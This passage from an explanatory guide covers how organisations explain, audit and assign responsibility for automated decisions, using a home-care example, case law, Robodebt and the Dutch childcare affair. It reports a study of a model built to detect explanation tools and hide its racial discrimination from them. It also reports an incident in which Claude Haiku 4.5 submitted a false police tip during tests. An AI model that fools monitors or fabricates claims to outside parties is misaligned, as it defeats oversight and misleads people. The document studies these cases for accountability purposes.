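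The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They can compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
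|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 14 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 28 | 13 | 26 | 11 |

The main reason is length of employment under one method and income under the other. Both answers are lawful, but an applicant who wants to know what to work on first would get different advice depending on the method.

A lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against an applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. A refused applicant therefore learns which factor counted but often not what the lender believes about it, which makes a false entry harder to spot.

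The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, wrote in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In a second circular on complex models, in 2023, the Bureau added that a lender may not simply tick the nearest item on a standard form if the real reason is something else. A bank that lowers a customer's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

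A circular only sets out the Bureau's reading of the law, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check the status of any they rely on. Congress put the duty to give specific reasons in the statute, which has no exception for models that are hard to explain, so the duty applies even if the guidance is withdrawn.

If each law applied to a cut like Ms R.'s, this is the least it would clearly entitle her to.

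| Law | When | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | On request, usually within a month | Which of her data the organisation used, and by what principles |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, with no fixed deadline | The software's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado | Within 30 days of the decision | The software's role, with the types and sources of data on request |
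| US credit law | With the refusal or on request | The main factors, without their values or effects |

An organisation that does only the legal minimum could easily leave out the one fact the person needs.

### From the decision record to a letter

The agency can write a more useful letter than any of these laws strictly requires, because it has Ms R.'s decision record. It should proceed in this order:

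1. Take the inputs and the formula version from the record, since the current file may have changed.
2. Rerun the case with each input removed, and list those that lowered the result.
3. Read the caseworker's reasons. If the caseworker decided on other grounds, those grounds are the principal reasons, whatever the formula did.
4. Add the source of each reason and the date when someone last confirmed it.
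5. Find a change that the person can check, and run it to make sure that the result is what the letter will promise.

In Ms R.'s case, the only reason on the list is the entry about her relative.

An agency in a hurry might send her this letter:

> Dear Ms R.,
>
> We have completed your assessment using our standard method. In line with our policies and your current circumstances, we have set your home care at 14 hours a week. If you disagree, you may appeal.

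Nothing in it is obviously false. If Ms R. appealed, she would probably write that she needs more than 14 hours of help, and the agency would reassess her mobility and find that the score of 4 is right. She might lose the appeal without anyone mentioning the relative.

The agency could instead write:

> Dear Ms R., from 13 April 2026 your home care will go down from 18 hours a week to 14. Our software calculated this figure, and a caseworker approved it. **Your hours are going down because our file lists a relative living with you**, which takes off four hours. You told us this on a form dated 14 May 2023, and nobody has checked it since. If no relative lives with you now, you should keep your 18 hours. You can call us or return the enclosed slip to let us know. We will ask you to sign a short statement, and you will keep 18 hours while we check. We also used some information about your health,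 but it did not lower your hours. You can see it in your online account, or we can go through it with you by phone. If you disagree for any other reason, you can ask for a review by a caseworker who has not worked on your case.

Ms R. can answer this letter with one phone call. She doesn't need to understand the formula or persuade anyone that she is ill enough.

In the earlier example, reviewers let 144 wrongful cuts through in a year. If 70% of the people affected recognised the mistake in a clear letter and reported it, 101 would get their hours back. The other 43 might be too ill or confused to deal with their post, so the agency can't replace careful review with clear letters.

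### When a convincing reason is the wrong one

A letter can be specific and readable but still give the wrong reasons for an outcome. This risk is small with the home-care formula but much greater with a complex model, because the deployer usually relies on a separate program to estimate the reasons.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer could hide a model's discrimination from two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both methods feed a model many artificially altered records and measure how its output changes. The researchers built a model that detected these records because they didn't resemble real people's. It discriminated by race when applied to real cases but used a harmless factor for the artificial ones, and the explanation methods often reported the harmless factor. Honest developers face a milder form of this problem whenever a model behaves differently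 on unrealistic records.

A language model can write a fluent letter, but the reasons it gives may omit factors that influenced its output. The agency should therefore base its letters on the record and test results. It can use a language model to simplify the wording, but a person or program must then check that the facts haven't changed.

Software can easily catch some false reasons before a letter goes out. It can correct the named fact, run the case again, and block the letter if the result differs from the one the letter states. This also stops a letter that names only one of two records when either would be enough for the deduction. But the check can't show what the caseworker was thinking. A caseworker who privately believed that Ms R. was exaggerating might still cite the relative, and Ms R. would then correct an entry that had not decided her case.

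### Choosing among many true counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularised counterfactual explanations in 2017, proposed looking for the smallest change to a person's data that would produce the desired result. In simplified form, the software searches for the file x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) = Σ wₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ|

among all files with that result. Here x is the person's real file, and the weight wₖ sets how much a change in the kth input counts.

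The home-care formula has 504 possible sets of inputs, and 22 of them give exactly 18 hours. If every weight is 1, these are among the closest to Ms R.'s file.

| Change to Ms R.'s file | Distance |
|---|---|
| No relative in the home | 1 |
| A dementia diagnosis and one more hospital stay | 2 |
| The highest mobility need and two more hospital stays | 3 |
| A dementia diagnosis, the highest mobility need and one fewer hospital stay | 3 |
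| Four more hospital stays | 4 |

The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have kept her hours if she had gone into hospital four more times. She could not act on that information, and might find it cruel.

The shortest distance picks out the right change here only because of the weights. If the agency gave the relative's entry a weight of 3, reasoning that households rarely change, the dementia diagnosis would come first and the outdated entry would not appear in the letter. An organisation could choose its weights to hide a weakness in its data, so it should set them in advance and record them in the audit trail.

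Distance is also a poor guide to what people need. Someone who suspects a mistake needs to see the facts most likely to be wrong, usually the oldest and any that nobody has confirmed. Someone refused a loan may accept that every fact is right and want to know what to change. The lender should then leave out things the applicant can't change, such as age, and probably offer two or three options, since one person may find it easier to repay a debt and another to borrow less.

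A counterfactual about a past decision can sound like a promise about the next one. If a lender writes that an extra €200 of monthly income would have been enough, the applicant may take on more shifts, apply again and be assessed by a new version of the model. The lender should state how long it will honour the figure, or make clear that it won't.

### Letters that other people open

A full explanation can harm the person it is meant for. Suppose an applicant has not told his son about his dementia diagnosis, and the son opens the post. A letter that lists every input would reveal the diagnosis. Omitting dementia status only from the letters of people who have a diagnosis would not help for long, because families who compared letters would soon learn what the omission meant.

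For this reason, the second letter to Ms R. names the relative but tells her she can get the health entries through her account or by telephone. The agency should use the same wording for everyone. If a health entry is the reason for a cut, the agency can write that a health record lowered the hours and explain how to find out which one. At each assessment, the agency could ask how the applicant wants to receive letters and who may help with them, since some people with dementia need a relative to read everything.

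Colorado's August draft would have required deployers to send the disclosure by two routes where possible, such as email and post. More people would have received it, but someone else in the household would also have had two chances to read it.

The explanation can also reveal information about a third person. Ms R. already knows where her relative lives, so in her case there is little to protect. But if a neighbour had reported that someone was living with her, the agency should tell her what it believes and that the information came from a member of the public. She can answer the claim without knowing the neighbour's name. If she insisted that she needed the name and the agency wanted to withhold it, an agency bound by the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling would have to refer the question to the data protection authority or a court.

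### Gaming

Once applicants know that a live-in relative reduces their allocation by four hours a week, some will claim to live alone. Keeping the formula secret offers limited protection, because it has only five unknown numbers (the starting figure and four weights). Five applicants whose files differ in the right ways could work it out from their inputs and results. A charity that helps with appeals could easily find five such applicants, so secrecy would mostly disadvantage people who don't know anyone to ask.

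The agency can ask for evidence, such as a signed statement, and check a random sample. It needs more evidence for facts that are easier to fake. An applicant can exaggerate their difficulty in walking during an assessor's visit, but can't easily alter hospital records.

People can respond to an explanation without gaming the system. For example, a borrower who repays a debt because the lender named it becomes a better risk. The case for secrecy is strongest in fraud detection, because the people who would study the reasons most closely include fraudsters. Even there, an organisation can usually keep its detection rules secret while telling an accused person which fact it believes to be false.

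### Should high-stakes systems be simple?

Several of these problems would shrink if organisations used models that people can understand directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for such models in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a simplified account of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because an account that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when the data is well structured and the inputs are meaningful.

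Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained an interpretable model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, a standard complex method. The researchers could also see that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Asthma patients in the training data had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some asthma patients. The researchers could find and remove the asthma effect in the interpretable model, but they might have missed it in a complex one.

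For data in tables, the evidence is mixed on whether simple models are less accurate than complex ones. This is the usual objection to simple models, since a patient or applicant may prefer a correct result to a clear one. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off. An additive model sums a separate effect for each input, as the home-care formula does, although the effects can be curves. But complex methods have also improved, and Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables clearly outperformed the leading tree-based methods on data sets of up to 10,000 rows. For images, speech and free text, interpretable models that work directly on the raw data are generally much less accurate than complex ones.

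Simple models also help people less than their supporters might hope. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), participants estimated flat prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

Accuracy figures don't show how many mistakes are corrected after the letter arrives. Suppose a complex model would reduce the 144 wrongful cuts that get past the agency's reviewers by a third, to 96, but its reasons are so unclear that only 10% of the people affected can get the mistake corrected. About 86 wrongful cuts would remain, compared with 43 under the formula and its clear letters. The formula does better in this example only if more than 40% of people recognise and report the error, which they might not if most are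 very ill.

Benchmarks would also miss Ms R.'s problem. If the agency tested both models on its own old files, neither would lose points for relying on an outdated entry, because the test data would contain the same entry.

The agency's formula has only four inputs, so there is little reason to give it up. Anyone who proposes a complex model for high-stakes decisions should first have to show, on the organisation's own cases, that a simple one is substantially worse. A complex model could still read hospital letters and propose how many stays to enter, leaving the formula to calculate the hours. If the model misread two stays as one, Ms R. could see the figure when she checked her health entries and tell the agency that she had been in hospital twice.

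## Auditing the records and assigning responsibility

In the earlier example, 43 people wrongly lose care and never report it, even though their letters explain the cut. The agency's records contain evidence of the mistake, but that evidence helps these people only if someone checks the records.

An incident in 2026 shows how long such evidence can go unread. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On the night of 18 July, the model filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the tip claimed the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information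 but did not cover submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police found their own copy among the website's records only after the company's call. Both organisations had stored the evidence for more than two months without noticing. A spam filter had kept the tip from investigators, so it did little harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable".

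On 23 July, five days after the tip, Anthropic began reviewing other records, the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and found incidents going back to April. The review eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At a minute each, a person would need about eight million hours to read them, so software has to do most of the reading. An agency with 12,000 assessments a year has a much easier job.

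### The audit procedure

An audit of the home-care agency's records has six steps:

1. Compare the number of decisions in the trail with a count from outside it.
2. Draw a random sample for people to read.
3. Replay the cases.
4. Compare the reasons that caseworkers gave with the measured influence of each input.
5. Check that the software stayed within its limits.
6. Report to someone who can stop the system.

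The auditor counts the records before sampling them because a sample drawn from the trail can't include a missing record. Suppose the mailing company posted 12,000 decision letters last year, but the trail contains only 11,940 decisions. The auditor should treat the 60 unmatched letters as defective records until somebody explains them.

The auditor should choose the sample, and only after the outside witnesses have received the checkpoints that cover those records. If the agency learned the case numbers earlier, its staff could alter the files first.

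A computer can replay all the formula's recommendations in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to replay only a sample. Software can also check in every case whether the caseworker's stated reason matches the information that influenced the recommendation. If a caseworker cut someone's hours "because mobility has improved", but only removing the relative's entry would restore the hours, the auditor should ask the caseworker about the mismatch. The caseworker may have had separate grounds for the cut, or may have copied the sentence from another file.

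To check the limits, the auditor searches the whole trail for cuts made without a caseworker's approval and for changes to the table of levels made without the director's approval. The auditor should also attempt a forbidden action on a test copy of the system, because a trail with no refused actions could mean that nobody attempted a forbidden action or that somebody had switched the check off.

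Because Ms R.'s outdated entry could pass all these checks, the auditor also has to telephone the applicants in the sample.

The report should go to the director of home care, who can halt the software, and should set a deadline for a written answer. The ombudsman should get a copy in case the director is part of the problem. After a failure, the EDPS recommends searching step by step for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat, and using the lessons in staff training.

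### How many records to read

Suppose 1% of the records were defective. The chance of drawing 299 at random without finding a single defect would be

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495, or just under 5%.

If an auditor reads 299 randomly chosen records and finds no defect, the auditor can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 1%. That could still mean up to 119 defective records among the 11,940 in the trail. With the 60 missing records, the total could be 179, or about 1.5% of all decisions.

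The result also applies only to the group the auditor sampled. A sample of 299 records from all assessments would include only about 90 cuts. If the auditor finds no defects in those 90, they can conclude only that the defect rate among cuts is below about 3.3%, which could still mean more than 100 defective records among the year's 3,600 cuts. Since cuts do the most harm, the agency should draw all 299 records from the cuts. Checking them would take about 150 hours, at half an hour each.

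The auditor must define in advance what counts as a defect and decide how many defects to tolerate. For each number tolerated, the table shows how many records the auditor must check to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the defect rate is below 1%.

| Defects found | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

If an auditor finds one defect among 299 records, reading another 174 and using the second row gives the agency a second chance to pass. Under this procedure, an agency with a true defect rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of the promised 5% or less.

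Random samples are poor at finding rare tampering. If someone has falsified five records, a 10% sample misses each one with a probability of 0.9, so the chance of including at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41%.

To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would have to read about 45% of the year's records, or roughly 5,400. Even then, a well-made forgery might look genuine.

Targeted checks against other records work better. Software can search all the cases for approvals that mention a phone call missing from the phone company's bill, cuts recorded on a day when the caseworker was on leave, or keys destroyed shortly after a complaint. The auditor then reads the cases the software finds.

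### Who should carry out the audit

The people with the best access to the records are usually the least independent.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own staff | Nearly everything, at short notice | Low | They may soften findings about their managers |
| An outside firm | What the contract allows | Moderate | The agency pays it and can replace it |
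| A regulator or ombudsman | What the law allows it to demand | High | It has few staff and often arrives late |

Ojewale and colleagues note that outside audits have been central to exposing discrimination by AI systems, even though outsiders typically see little of an organisation's internal logs. Even a regulator with legal powers can depend on what an agency chooses to tell it. A royal commission later found that two departments had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of Australia's Robodebt scheme.

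The home-care agency should have its own staff run the automated checks every month and hire an outside firm to read a sample of the records every year. The firm should have a fixed term and report to the ombudsman as well as the agency, so that it has less reason to please the director.

### Many hands and the nearest human

Once an audit has found a defect, somebody has to answer for it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to an outcome that it is hard to identify anyone responsible for it. Software adds to the number of contributors. Ojewale and colleagues describe AI systems that combine one company's model with a second company's training and a third's platform, and note that failures often emerge where the parts meet. When they do, each company can truthfully report that its own part worked.

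Blame may instead fall on one person who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents with automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system.

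*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies this idea to a crash in 2018, when an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert.

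*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that the nearest operator is often not the most culpable person but may be the easiest to sue. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) offers a way to measure how much an operator contributed to an outcome. If a strict procedure requires an operator to do whatever the automation indicates, the operator makes no difference to the outcome and has no causal responsibility for it. By this measure, Australia's aged-care delegates bear no causal responsibility for the algorithm's result, because they cannot replace it.

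Limiting a reviewer's options may not make them hold anyone else more responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which an AI system left the people overseeing it with six, four, two or one possible interventions. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were.

A caseworker who had 25 minutes, a telephone and the power to grant 18 hours should answer for skipping the call to Ms R. If a manager had allowed only five minutes, most of the responsibility would be the manager's. The audit trail should therefore include each day's workload and staffing. Otherwise it would show that the caseworker approved the recommendation, but not that there was no time for the call.

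### How the law divides liability

In general, a developer is responsible for making sure its system works as documented and for disclosing the system's known limits. The deployer is responsible for the use it chose, the data it supplied, the staff it provided and the decision to keep the system running. Reviewers are responsible for using their time and authority honestly, although an injured person usually sues the reviewer's employer.

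The Colorado General Assembly wrote part of this division into law. If a decision that software materially influenced leads to a lawsuit under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court assigns the developer and the deployer each a share of the fault. Suppose a private care company and its software supplier owe a customer $100,000, and the court finds the company 70% at fault. The company owes $70,000 and the supplier $30,000. The Act does not itself make either liable for the other's share, so if the supplier is bankrupt, the customer may never receive the $30,000.

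The EU's GDPR protects the injured person better in this respect. If two organisations are responsible for damage from the same unlawful processing, the person can claim the full amount from either one, which can then recover the other's share.

A Colorado developer is not liable under these rules if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer did not intend, document, market or contract for. If a company bought software to plan carers' routes and used it to cut hours, only the company would be at fault. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* calls this a significant change from the 2024 law.

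Software suppliers often ask customers to indemnify them, that is, to cover their legal losses. Colorado's Act voids any clause that would make one party pay for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions, so the supplier in the example can't use its contract to pass its $30,000 back to the care company. It can still buy insurance, and it can enforce an indemnity for uses it never intended if it gave the deployer the documentation the Act requires. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

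These rules cover only discrimination. A private customer who lost care because of an outdated entry would normally have to rely on contract or negligence law. But under the Act, using software is no defence to a breach of any other legal duty, so the company could not blame the formula.

### What the contract must secure

A deployer can't answer for a system if the developer holds the evidence. Colorado requires a developer to give deployers the information they need for their notices to consumers, and to tell them if it withholds any. The developer must also announce material updates "within a reasonable time", which could be after the updates take effect.

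Suppose a supplier raised the deduction for a live-in relative from three hours to four and announced the change a month later. The home-care agency would by then have run about 1,000 assessments without knowing which rule applied. If 40% of applicants have a relative on file, the change would have affected 400 of them. The contract should therefore go further than the law and secure:

- complete decision records in a format that the agency can read without the supplier's software
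- notice of each new version before it takes effect, with time to test it and a way to return to the old one
- access for the agency's auditors and regulators to the supplier's logs, test results and relevant staff
- a fixed deadline for reporting faults, including faults that another customer discovered
- preservation of the records if the contract ends, the supplier fails or someone sues.

The agency should test these rights before it needs them, for example by asking the supplier to provide the full records of 20 randomly chosen cases within a week.

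### Robodebt

Official inquiries into two public-sector failures show how it can become unclear who is responsible even when documents exist. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office supplied annual totals. If someone did not provide payslips, the software often spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

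Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads their annual income of 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so they appear to have had an income while unemployed. The software then calculated a debt, and the person had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The Australian government lacked a record of each person's actual income in each fortnight, and no rule stopped it from demanding money without one. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

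The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that warnings had existed from the start. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal ministers approved did not mention this. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts based on averaging. The department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but officials left its advice in draft.

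In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. It could not punish those who had left the public service. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. The government has refunded debts and paid compensation, so taxpayers have borne most of the financial cost.

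### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model that scored applications for childcare benefit by risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to staff for review. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff did not learn why an application had scored high, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be.

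The model was only part of the affair. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the tax office often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small error. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid their own €500 contribution might have to repay it all. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deep into debt.

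The reason for each suspicion was not recorded, so neither the reviewers nor the parents could examine it. There was also no ban on using nationality to estimate risk, and no rule that kept repayments in proportion to the error. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), criticised officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. An internal lawyer had advised in 2017 that the tax office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

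The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and led the next government. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, a payment from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The resignation was a political consequence, but it did not make clear who had chosen nationality as an input or who had ignored the lawyer's advice.

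In both countries, a lawyer had described the problem years before the government stopped, but nobody with the power to act was required to reply. The home-care agency's audit trail should therefore also include legal warnings, tribunal rulings and audit findings, each with a named person who must answer by a set date. If nobody answers by then, the software should stop proposing the cuts at issue.

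### Who owns Ms R.'s error

Suppose the caseworker had skipped the call and approved 14 hours, and Ms R. had received the lower award for ten weeks before an auditor phoned her. The auditor could use the record to trace the error to its source.

| Person or organisation | What they did | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ms R. | Gave a true answer in May 2023 | None for that answer |
| The clerk | Entered it correctly two days later | None |
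| The developer | Supplied a formula that calculated correctly and flagged the old entry | None, unless the contract required the software to block such entries |
| The caseworker | Saw the flag and did not call | Some, if there was time to call |
| The director of home care | Let an entry almost three years old reduce someone's care | Most |

Ms R. might share some responsibility if the agency had clearly told her to report changes in her household. But the GDPR requires the agency to keep its data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The agency cannot leave that duty to people who may be too ill to write. The director could have had the software ask applicants about old entries before it calculated their hours.

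The agency's list of data gives the source, purpose and legal basis of each input, but does not name anyone who has to keep it current. The director approved that list and should therefore add an owner for every input. The director should also explain to Ms R. why she lost 40 hours of care, even though the caseworker's name is on the letter.
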